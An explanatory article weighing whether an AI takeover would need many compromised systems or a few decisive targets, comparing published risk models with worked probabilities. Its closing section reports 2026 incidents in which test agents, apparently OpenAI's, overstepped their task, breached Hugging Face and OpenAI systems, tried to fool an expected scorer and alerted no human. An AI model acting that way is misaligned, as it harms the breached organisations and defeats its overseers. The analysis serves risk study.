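# Whether AI takeover needs many compromised systems or a few decisive targets

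## What it means for a takeover to need many targets or few

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Most writing on the subject concerns misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. How dangerous such a system would be depends partly on whether it would have to compromise many systems or only a few decisive targets.

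In the many-institutions picture, the AI has to defeat armies, governments, police forces, electricity companies and rival AI developers. Each has its own staff and ways of fighting back, and the AI must get past most of them at roughly the same time. In the single-breach picture, humanity has already lost once the AI copies itself off its developer's computers or gains control of the system that launches a state's nuclear missiles. Takeover looks far-fetched in the first picture, because every extra institution is another chance for the AI to fail, but hard to prevent in the second, because defenders can lose through one mistake.

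Published scenarios rarely match either picture exactly. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* describes a "classic takeover" in which an AI escapes from its developers in a single breach, but must then secretly gather influence and resources before it strikes. His "gradual takeover" is as broad as the many-institutions picture, but the AIs don't have to defeat anyone, because companies, governments and individuals voluntarily hand over functions until they depend on the systems. Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes a route closer to a pure single breach, called "disaster waiting to happen", in which equipment capable of causing a catastrophe already exists behind a narrow authorization check.

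### Takeover, advantage, targets and routes

Taking over is harder than causing great damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes recoverable disasters from permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic means of regaining it. An AI that blacked out a continent for a month would do enormous harm, but it would not have taken over if people then restored the power and removed the AI. An AI that quietly gained permanent control of every government would have taken over, even if nobody died.

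To take over, an AI would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a level of advantage sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in Barrett and Baum, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, 2016). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also applies the term to the lead that powerful AI might give a state. Sotala adds a lower bar, *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society without dominating it. He defines a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

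Sotala points out that whoever has the authority to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with no more than human intelligence, so an AI in that position would have a major strategic advantage. That advantage might still be far from decisive, because other nuclear states would remain armed and the AI would need electricity, working hardware and someone or something to maintain both after the war. According to the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may well be harder to achieve than destruction. How hard it is depends on the opposition, so technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

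A *target* is a system, organisation or person whose compromise would help the AI, such as a developer's servers or an official who can authorize a weapons launch. Some targets are only *stepping stones*, such as a contractor's email account, which has little value in itself but may make a more valuable target easier to reach. A *route* is a complete path from the AI's starting position to takeover. A *sufficient set* is a group of targets, as small as possible, whose capture completes a route. Suppose an AI could take over by controlling both a leading AI company and its home country's army, but not with either alone. The company and the army then form a sufficient set of two. Another route's sufficient set might contain one target or forty.

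Engineers call the same idea a *minimal cut set*. They use it with fault trees, which are diagrams that work backwards from an accident through the combinations of failures that could produce it. AIChE's glossary entry *Minimal Cut Set Approach* defines a minimal cut set as the smallest combination of component and human failures that together cause the accident. If the set has only one member, that member is a single point of failure, as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* notes. In the single-breach picture, human civilization has at least one single point of failure.

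Fault trees, however, came out of industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers know their components. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, warn that the classical methods assume analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, and that AI systems working in open-ended environments fit this assumption poorly. Any claim about how many targets would be enough for a takeover is therefore a judgement about particular cases, and analysts may have missed a smaller set that would also be enough.

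### Four questions that "conjunctive or disjunctive" runs together

Writers on AI risk usually ask whether the risk is conjunctive or disjunctive. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a conjunctive model as one in which disaster requires several conditions to hold together, so disaster is at most as likely as the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. The entry's conjunctive example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022), which gives six conditions that must all come true. Its disjunctive example is *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares 2022), which gives several failures, any of which ends in ruin.

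These labels are useful for describing a model, but two people can argue about them while answering different questions, of which there are at least four.

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, lists four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and stresses that they can occur together. More routes help the AI, but perhaps by less than the count suggests. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), a computer-security article, represents attacks as branching diagrams in which alternatives cost the attacker only as much as the cheapest one, while required steps cost the sum of them all. So adding twenty expensive routes changes little for an attacker who already has a cheap one.

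**How many targets does each route need?** This is the size of the sufficient set, and it separates the two opening pictures. A threat can have many routes and still need many targets on each. Suppose there are five routes, each requiring three targets, with no targets shared between routes and an independent 10% chance of capturing each target. Each route then succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, and the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is about 0.5%. A single route that needs only one target, with the same 10% chance of capture, is twenty times as likely to succeed. Matching it would take more than a hundred of the three-target routes.

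Requiring more steps to capture a target makes it harder to capture but doesn't increase the number of targets a takeover needs. In Schneier's example, a thief who hopes to overhear the combination to a safe must both listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the combination aloud. If capturing a target takes three independent steps, each with a 46% chance of success, an attempt succeeds about 10% of the time. An AI might need twenty difficult steps to reach one command system and need no other target.

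The number of targets an AI must compromise is different from the number of things that must go right for humanity to be safe. For a fixed list of targets, one number determines the other. If any one of ten breaches is enough for the AI, defenders must prevent all ten; if the AI needs all ten, preventing one is enough. But the lists in the literature mostly contain things other than targets. Soares's list of what must go right includes solving the technical problem of alignment and having developers whose internal workings let them deploy the technology safely. Humanity might fail at both and still face an AI that had to capture fifty institutions. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, by contrast, six conditions must all hold before catastrophe, so preventing any one is enough, but only one of the six ("containment fails") has much to do with capturing anything.

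Realistic models mix conjunctive and disjunctive logic, so calling one simply "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" leaves out most of its content. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes risk assessments in which any one of several sequences of events is enough to cause an accident, but every event in that sequence must occur. An assessment of the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of such sequences. Luuk's model of a fast takeover is much smaller. It has a chain of required conditions, one of which can be met in two ways, because the AI may either have the knowledge it needs at the outset or acquire it quickly.

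### Ten independent targets

Suppose there are $n$ targets, and the AI captures each with probability $p$, independently of the others. There are three cases:

- If any one target suffices, the chance of success is $1-(1-p)^n$.
- If the AI needs all of them, the chance is $p^n$.
- If it needs at least $k$ of them, whichever they are, the chance is $\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$.

The sum in the last case is the upper tail of the binomial distribution, and it reduces to the other two formulas when $k=1$ and $k=n$. It describes a *threshold requirement*, which is arguably the most natural reading of "the AI must defeat most institutions". *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a NASA reliability worksheet by Adams, illustrates it with a rescue that needs six of eight helicopters to work. If each helicopter is 80% reliable, the rescue succeeds about 80% of the time.

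Now let $n=10$ and $p=0.1$. An AI that needs any one of the ten targets succeeds about 65% of the time. An AI that needs at least three succeeds about 7% of the time. An AI that needs all ten has a one in ten billion chance. The targets are equally well defended in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from how many targets the AI needs.

The 65% figure holds only if each of the ten is sufficient alone, which is easy to assume without checking. NASA's handbook discusses the "parts count" method, which treats every component failure as fatal and adds up the probabilities. In its example, two amplifiers back each other up, and each fails with probability one in a thousand. Adding these gives two in a thousand. But 90% of the failures leave the other amplifier working, and counting only the failures that would bring down the system gives two in ten thousand. Someone who counts every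 breach of an important institution as a possible takeover would overestimate the risk in the same way, perhaps by much more than a factor of ten.

### When targets fall together

A probability of one in ten billion is not believable for anything in this area, and the mistake is assuming that the targets fall independently. A *common cause* is one event or flaw that makes many targets fall together. Čepin notes in *Common Cause Failures* that when backup components share a root cause of failure, the chance that they all fail is larger than the product of their separate chances. Redundancy then protects much less than it appears to. AI could itself be a common cause. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may be correlated. For example, if ten ministries run the same AI model, a single flaw in it could compromise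 all of them.

If the example also includes an event with probability 0.05 that captures all ten targets at once, and everything else stays the same, the chance of capturing all ten becomes $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1^{10}$, or about 5%. That is roughly 500 million times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the common cause.

Part of this increase occurs because each target's total chance of falling rises from 10% to 14.5% when the new event is added. The last column of the table removes this effect by lowering the separate chances until each target's total is back at 10%.

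| What the AI needs | Independent targets | Common cause added | Common cause, each target's total kept at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 65% | 67% | 45% |
| At least three | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| All ten | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 5% |

With the total fixed, correlation between failures hurts defenders badly if the AI needs every target. It helps them slightly if the AI needs only one, because failures that bunch together leave more cases in which nothing fails. If the AI needs three of the ten targets, correlation hardly matters with these particular numbers.

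Targets can also affect each other without any shared flaw. If capturing one particular target gave the AI a 90% chance at each of the other nine, its chance of capturing all ten would be about 4%. Alarms can lower the AI's chances. The 65% chance of capturing at least one target applies if the AI can fail at one and carry on to the next. If people shut it down after its first failure, it gets only one attempt, and its chance drops to 10%. If each failure has an even chance of leading to shutdown, the figure is about 18%.

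The number of targets means little unless we know whether they fail independently. Compromising ten institutions could be close to impossible if their failures are independent, or a one-in-twenty event if they are strongly correlated. Jackson and colleagues observe that some of the simpler models in cybersecurity treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. Multiplying small probabilities for many institutions has the same weakness without a reason to think they would fail separately.

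The number of targets an AI needs matters to defenders because it determines whether one unprotected system is a local problem or could allow a takeover. Suppose defenders protect eight of the ten targets perfectly and leave the other two unchanged. If the AI needs three targets, the takeover threat is gone, and the two weak systems are a problem only for their owners. If it needs only one, it still succeeds 19% of the time, so protecting the last two is very valuable. Poor security in a hospital network might be only a local problem or might help enable a takeover, depending on what an AI could reach from the network and how many better-defended places share its flaws.

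## Arguments that takeover has many routes and that each route has many steps

Two of the best-known arguments about AI risk seem to contradict each other. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, multiplied six probabilities and put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks ruin is more than 90% likely because so many things have to go right to prevent it. Neither argument includes a count of the systems an AI would have to capture. In most published arguments, that number is an assumption inside one of the steps.

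### Many kinds of route

Critics often object that AI takeover requires a long series of events, in which the AI has to escape and become powerful enough to take over the world, all before anyone notices. Sotala replied in 2016 that there are several pathways to takeover and any of them could be enough, so blocking one still leaves the others.

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2018) builds scenarios by choosing one option for each of five factors: how large an advantage the AI gains, when it turns against people, where its dangerous capabilities come from, how it becomes autonomous, and how many AIs there are. For example, an AI might become autonomous by escaping, or because its owners release it. It might also stay officially confined while its owners follow its advice so faithfully that it is effectively in charge.

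If two of the five dimensions had three options and the others had two, there would already be 72 combinations. These aren't independent chances of disaster, because many share an assumption, such as that developers fail to give the AI the goals they intended, and would all be much less likely if that assumption were wrong. Some combinations also end in a major strategic advantage short of takeover.

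Sotala's most relevant idea about targets is that of *crucial capabilities*, the abilities an AI would need to cause a catastrophe or take over. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI could be worse than most people at many tasks and still be dangerous if it were good enough at one of these. It would need more skill to threaten a well-defended society than a poorly defended one.

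A crucial capability could reduce the number of separate captures an AI needs, or it could just make each capture easier. Suppose two AIs are both excellent at breaking into computers. The first has to find a new way into each organization, while the second has found a flaw in software that all the organizations run, which gives it a common cause of failure to exploit. So Sotala gives good reasons to expect many routes, but doesn't settle how many targets each route needs.

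### Where the number of targets is hidden

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. His premises follow, each with the probability he gave it in 2021, assuming the earlier premises are true.

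| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
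| 5. This power-seeking scales until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to above 10%.

Only the fifth premise bears on how many targets an AI needs. The first four concern whether people build and deploy dangerous systems and whether those systems misbehave on a large scale, and the sixth concerns how bad it would be to lose control. If we keep the other five probabilities and set the fifth at 5%, on the assumption that the AI would have to defeat a great many institutions, the total falls to about 0.6%. If we set it at 100%, on the assumption that one breach would be enough and some AI would surely manage it, the total rises to about 13%. That is the highest total the other five probabilities allow, so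 someone who accepts Carlsmith's 2021 numbers for them would still think catastrophe unlikely even if a single breach were enough.

The fifth premise also covers several different routes to takeover. The power-seeking only has to disempower humanity "in aggregate", so it could come from one AI or from many that compete with each other. Carlsmith compares our position with that of chimpanzees, who are disempowered even though no single human rules the world. His 40% estimate therefore includes a single breach, a broad campaign and a gradual accumulation of small losses, and is not split among them.

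Barrett and Baum had already drawn a structure of this kind in 2016, as a fault tree without probabilities. The tree covers all the targets with a single condition, that "containment fails". Barrett and Baum define containment as any measure that keeps the AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, so by definition the AI can dominate the world once containment has failed. The tree includes measures that might restrain the AI, such as other AIs that act as enforcers, but it has no branches for the separate governments or armies the AI might still have to overcome.

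It isn't always clear how the pieces of the tree fit together, either. Under "containment fails" there are two barriers, limits on the AI's self-improvement and restrictions on the superintelligence that results if those limits fail. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either barrier fails, then that it fails if the AI gets past both. If each barrier had an independent 10% chance of failing, containment would have a 19% chance of failing under the first reading and 1% under the second. Elsewhere in the tree they label some connections "AND/OR?" because they don't know which is right. This leaves defenders without much idea of what to fix first. Jackson and colleagues similarly find work on catastrophic AI risk more broadly difficult to use directly for setting priorities among safety measures.

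### Ruin as the default

Soares wrote his post for people who thought he was predicting an unlikely sequence of disasters. In his view survival is the unlikely sequence. His requirements fall into three groups:

- The state of the world has to allow a good outcome. For instance, at least one leading organization needs enough time to build an AI, align it and use it to help.
- Researchers have to solve the technical problem, which includes noticing every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it.
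- The organizations that get there first have to work well internally. They must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and they must not leak the technology.

When people fail at any of these, the mistake is human and no AI has captured anything. Soares's list includes leaks, for instance, because a leak lets less careful developers build the same technology.

A commenter called titotal objected that Soares assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. The commenter thought the real probability was quite low. If there is a 90% chance that humanity fails in one of Soares's ways, but the resulting AI has only an even chance of winning, the risk is 45% rather than 90%.

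Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a weak standard to beat. Evolution didn't select our brains for science, and most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. His main example was the board game Go, where a human last beat the best AI only about a year after an AI first beat a human professional. AlphaGo Zero, a later program, overtook 2,500 years of human play after about 72 hours of playing itself. He also guessed that we already have more than enough hardware to run a human-level AI.

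These are reasons to expect a large gap in ability, though Bensinger acknowledged that Go doesn't prove there is a similar gap in sciences that depend on physical data. They are weaker reasons to expect an AI to win, because a rogue AI, unlike a Go program, might start with fewer resources than its opponents and face opponents who can change the rules or switch it off. Bensinger's conclusion also differs slightly from the premise titotal was questioning. He argues that at least one early system would be capable enough to defeat humans, but whether it would be in a position to do so depends partly on the obstacles it faces. If the gap in ability were large enough, however, the number of targets might not matter much, because the AI could capture as many as it needed.

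### When multiplying goes wrong

Both Carlsmith's kind of argument and Soares's can go wrong if probabilities are multiplied carelessly. The error that makes an event look too unlikely is usually called the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone lists stages that all have to happen, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies these into a tiny number. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, anyone can do this to almost any claim with enough effort.

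The standard example is Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) describes how Silver reached this number by giving Trump a 50% chance at each of six stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, objected that Silver should have asked how likely Trump was to pass each stage given that he had passed the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived five stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the sixth is probably well above 50%. If the six chances had been 50%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, Trump's overall chance would have been about 8%.

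Multiplying the steps' probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. Carlsmith explicitly conditions his premises on the earlier ones, so he avoids the simplest version of the mistake. But *The multiple stage fallacy*, on the EA Forum, warns that even people who know the rule find it hard to update far enough when they only imagine that the earlier steps came true.

Carlsmith's fifth premise assumes his fourth, that AIs have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. Such damage would be evidence that AIs are more capable, or our defenses weaker, than we now expect, which should raise the probability of the fifth premise. But it would also frighten governments into acting, which should lower it. Carlsmith discusses such "warning shots" and doubts that they would be enough, partly because some developers would press ahead anyway. It isn't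 obvious which effect is larger, and a reader could reasonably choose a probability well away from his 40%.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns that a long list of alternatives can make an event look too likely, just as a long list of requirements can make it look too unlikely. Suppose someone lists twenty independent routes to takeover and gives each a 5% chance. The chance that at least one works is then 64%. If the right figure for each route was 1%, the total should have been 18%. Counting overlapping routes as separate also inflates the total.

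Soares's list of requirements is vulnerable to this second error, an objection he raises himself and calls the "dual fallacy". If humanity had to meet ten requirements and had an independent 50% chance of meeting each, its chance of meeting them all would be about one in a thousand. But a civilization that can solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the others, so Soares accepts that humanity's chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances. He also notes that some requirements trade off against each other. For example, a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run organization.

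He responds that the correlation comes mostly from humanity's general competence, which he rates very low. He cites as evidence the US government's early response to COVID-19, including its restrictions on private testing. His remaining hope is largely that he is wrong about humanity's competence. If there were a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet every requirement, survival would be at least 10% likely no matter how many more items he added to the list. His conclusion therefore depends more on his view of human competence than on the length of the list.

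Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the importance of factors such as capability, autonomy and access varies between pathways, and that each transition within a pathway needs its own evidence, so they don't calculate risk with a single multiplication. Blocking an essential transition makes that pathway less likely, but it lowers the overall risk only to the extent that the AI can't take another pathway or exploit a shared weakness to get around the block.

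### A chain with an authorization check

Luuk sets out a chain of six conditions for a *fast* catastrophe, where fast means within minutes to a couple of weeks and slow means months to years:

- **T1.** A superintelligent agent exists.
- **T2.** It either has the knowledge it needs already (T2a) or lacks some of it (T2b).
- **T3.** If it lacks knowledge, it acquires the rest quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
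- **T4.** It turns its knowledge into catastrophic control quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- **T5.** Enough control and enough knowledge together make it competent to cause a catastrophe.
- **T6.** It misuses this competence quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

Luuk's Proposition 1 combines them:

$$T1 \land (T2a \lor (T2b \land T3a)) \land T4a \land T5 \land T6a \Rightarrow Z^*$$

Here $Z^*$ is "catastrophic supremacy", in which the agent achieves world-shaping impact. The conditions are sufficient for this but not necessary, because a catastrophe could also happen slowly or by accident. Defenders who prevent one of the conditions block the fast route but may leave slower ones open.

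The number of targets is again implicit, this time in T4. Luuk treats control as a score that must pass a threshold, which an AI might do by capturing one system or dozens. In the first of his three typical routes, "disaster waiting to happen", the authorization check may be the only target. Using the equipment behind it might still take anything from one button press to hundreds of operations in an exact order, which would add steps without adding targets. In "digital-first escalation", the AI can learn what it needs and gain control entirely through computers, so both happen fast. In "physical-domain innovation", the AI has to invent something new and test it in the real world, which takes too long for a fast takeover however intelligent the AI is.

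Even a "disaster waiting to happen" may not lead to takeover, because an AI that reaches $Z^*$ through one authorization check might still have only a major strategic advantage.

Luuk argues that authorization checks are among the best defenses and supports this with a simulation. An agent searches through a pool of hypotheses, most of them useless, and each test takes time. Confirming one hypothesis can unlock others. Intelligence is the probability that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. It is 10% for the "regular" agent and 90% for the "superintelligent" one. To represent authorization checks, Luuk takes the ten hypotheses that the most others depend on and makes them take 20 times as long to test in the digital scenario and 5 times as long in the physical one. The table gives each agent's average time to finish over 100 runs.

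| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no checks | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with checks | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no checks | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with checks | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Luuk concludes that checks slow a superintelligent agent disproportionately, which is true in relative terms. In the digital scenario, the superintelligent agent takes 4.9 times as long with checks as without them, and the regular agent takes 1.6 times as long. But the checks add more time to the regular agent's total (about 56 units, against 41), and the superintelligent agent with checks still finishes well before the regular agent without them.

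The simulation is also very abstract. It has no institutions, weapons or defenders, and a "check" is just a test that takes longer. Nobody refuses the agent permission, notices what it is doing or shuts it down, and the agent can't steal someone else's approval. Luuk says the simulation illustrates the consequences of his framework and is not an empirical model of deployed AI systems. He says its strongest assumption is that greater intelligence never makes a test faster. The simulated version of "disaster waiting to happen" contains no checks, so we can't infer from the results how well a narrow authorization boundary would hold. The results do support the modest point that compulsory delays take up time that a very capable agent can't avoid by thinking better. The extra time helps only if someone is watching and able to intervene.

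### Stronger and weaker AIs

How many routes an AI has, and how easily it can capture each target, depend on how capable it is compared with its opponents. In a later essay on when to worry about power-seeking, Carlsmith argues that much of the classic literature imagines an AI so superior that it could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI could ignore the risk of failure, and blocking one of its routes would achieve little. If it disliked some method, such as killing people, it could probably find another.

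A weaker AI has to find a particular route that works, and it might fail. Defenders can hope to identify and close the few routes within its reach. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* makes the related point that an AI that outperforms the best individual humans does not necessarily outperform large organizations with good technology, including trustworthy AI.

A more capable AI can have a better chance of takeover even if it must capture more targets. An AI with an independent 90% chance of capturing each of ten targets would capture all ten about 35% of the time. That is five times the 7% chance of the weaker AI in the earlier example, which had a 10% chance at each target and needed only three. Luuk considers the extreme case, in which every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that leads to its most critical controls and a superintelligence will find it. He accepts that restricting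 the AI's control would then be futile, leaving only alignment, but he denies that this follows from superintelligence alone. The AI would have to find the flaw, get the access it needs to exploit it, and act before anyone responded, and whether it could do so depends on the particular system.

The number of targets can also affect whether a weaker AI tries at all. Carlsmith compares an AI's best "rogue" option with its best option for carrying on normally. What matters is how likely the rogue option is to succeed, how much the AI wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it is already. In a simple version, let $V_S$ be the value to the AI of success, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the path, $V_F$ the value of failure and $V_N$ the value of carrying on. An AI that maximizes expected value attempts a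 takeover when its chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{V_N - V_F}{V_S - V_F}$$

An AI that values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and normal work at 60 would attempt takeover only if its chance of success were above 60%. If it needed to capture one target and had a 70% chance of doing so, it would try. If it needed to capture two such targets, and the outcomes were independent, its chance would fall to 49%, which would deter it from trying, and it would go on working normally.

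This kind of deterrence fails if the AI has little to lose. If normal work were worth only 5 to it, it would attempt a takeover even if it had to capture eight targets, because its chance of success would still be nearly 6%. For example, in Sotala's scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs", several AIs act against humanity despite poor odds because each expects a more capable rival to win if it waits. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

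Carlsmith thinks it is "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI capabilities rose extremely fast. But he doesn't take this for granted, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist by then, some of them working to improve security and monitor their successor, and rival projects might be close behind. These other systems would be additional obstacles to a takeover.

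AIs used to defend against a takeover might also be unreliable. Carlsmith distinguishes AIs that coordinate from AIs that go rogue separately. For example, people might ask company B's AI to help stop company A's, but company B's AI might start seeking power for itself, without any deal between the two. Company A's AI would then have one fewer opponent without having captured anything. This is more likely if the two companies trained their systems in similar ways, and even more likely if the guard is a copy of the AI it is meant to guard.

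## What AI agents breached in 2026 and what it gave them

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. Arguments about takeover mostly have to assume how many targets AI agents can reach and whether reaching them gives the agents any power. This attack and the other breaches of 2026 are evidence on both questions.

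The two fullest accounts of the attack came out on August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers the systems the agents reached. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents reasoned and worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used AI agents for much of the reading. They describe these agents as often unreliable, so many of their figures are rough.

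### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve secret data called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without open access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure everything the models could do. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

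In May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in a shared store of software packages. An OpenAI team noticed some of this by the end of the month. On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the store. A security alert the next day led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and resumed testing on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

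On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the same spot as a message board. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test had no automated check of how the flag was found. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. They spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked.

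On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data, and hundreds of other agents stopped their other work to join in. By the afternoon another agent was running its own commands on the servers. Within 13 hours of that, the agents had administrator-level or near-administrator access in several clusters (groups of computers managed together).

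Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some time, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Many recognized that it was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. When one agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes AIs will guard against each other, although nobody had asked these agents to do so and some noted that they had no obvious way to report what they saw. About 95% of the agents were also copies of a single model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release.

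The attack ended in stages. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven of the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but don't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI didn't realize that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, after an alert about a separate intrusion into its own network. OpenAI then shut down the model and locked away its weights. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' scores did not improve.

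### What the agents reached

OpenAI's technical report gives enough detail to list the main systems and what each one gave the agents.

| Owner | System reached | What the agents could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 data-processing servers | Run their own commands, with full control of at least one machine |
| Hugging Face | Server clusters | Inspect one with administrator-level access, and start a highly privileged program in another |
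| Hugging Face | Private source code | Download four repositories and propose a change, which never reached users |
| Hugging Face | Credentials for cloud accounts, databases, the company's private network and staff messaging | Get past network protections and copy more private data |
| OpenAI | Store of software packages | Act as administrator (June 26, July 13 and July 19) |
| OpenAI | Research cluster | Act as administrator (July 19) |
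| OpenAI | Store of passwords and keys | Read 956 entries, including credentials for a security-monitoring tool |
| OpenAI | Cloud network | Set up connections that may have exposed some research systems to the internet |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | One application | Run commands and reach the internet more easily |
| A user of an unnamed storage company | One account | Store files and credentials for later use |

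The administrator access to a research cluster, which the technical report confirms, is the most serious of these breaches for an AI developer. The report also shows that the agents responsible ran on a different internal model and in a separate test from those in the Hugging Face attack, and that their intrusion contributed nothing to that attack. However, they found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, used them to regain control of the package store, and then took over the cluster. A compromised intermediate system can evidently stay useful after the agents that compromised it have stopped running.

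OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 that day. By 14:43 the agents had read the 956 passwords and keys. At 17:34 an agent solved the challenge the test had set. Responders began stopping the tests three minutes later, about five and a half hours after the alert.

The 41 servers are closer to one target than to 41, because they did the same job and had the same flaws, so an agent that could take over one could probably take over the others. Many of the credentials also came from the same few places. If we count organizations instead, the agents got deep into two companies, and they also used one customer's application at Modal and one user's account at the storage company. Modal says that its platform was not compromised, and OpenAI found no damage to the storage company beyond the use of that account.

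Nothing in the table was enough for a takeover by itself. OpenAI says the incident had no effect on its products or its customers' data, and its account does not list model weights among what the agents obtained. The proposed change to Hugging Face's code might have given the agents a way to reach the company's many users if it had been released, but it was closed as a draft.

The agents also faced weaker defenses than they would have in OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests after the event, and these protections wouldn't help much against an AI whose developer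 had left them off.

### Breaches elsewhere

Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's broke into real organizations. Anadolu Agency reported in July that they had breached three during cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs on the live internet.

In October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said AI companies had told it that their agents had reached the live systems of several Indian organizations during research and testing. Aryan reported in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the agents had read business records, including personal data, and that none of the organizations had noticed. An unnamed official quoted in The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* said that the models came from OpenAI and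 Anthropic and that the damage was relatively limited.

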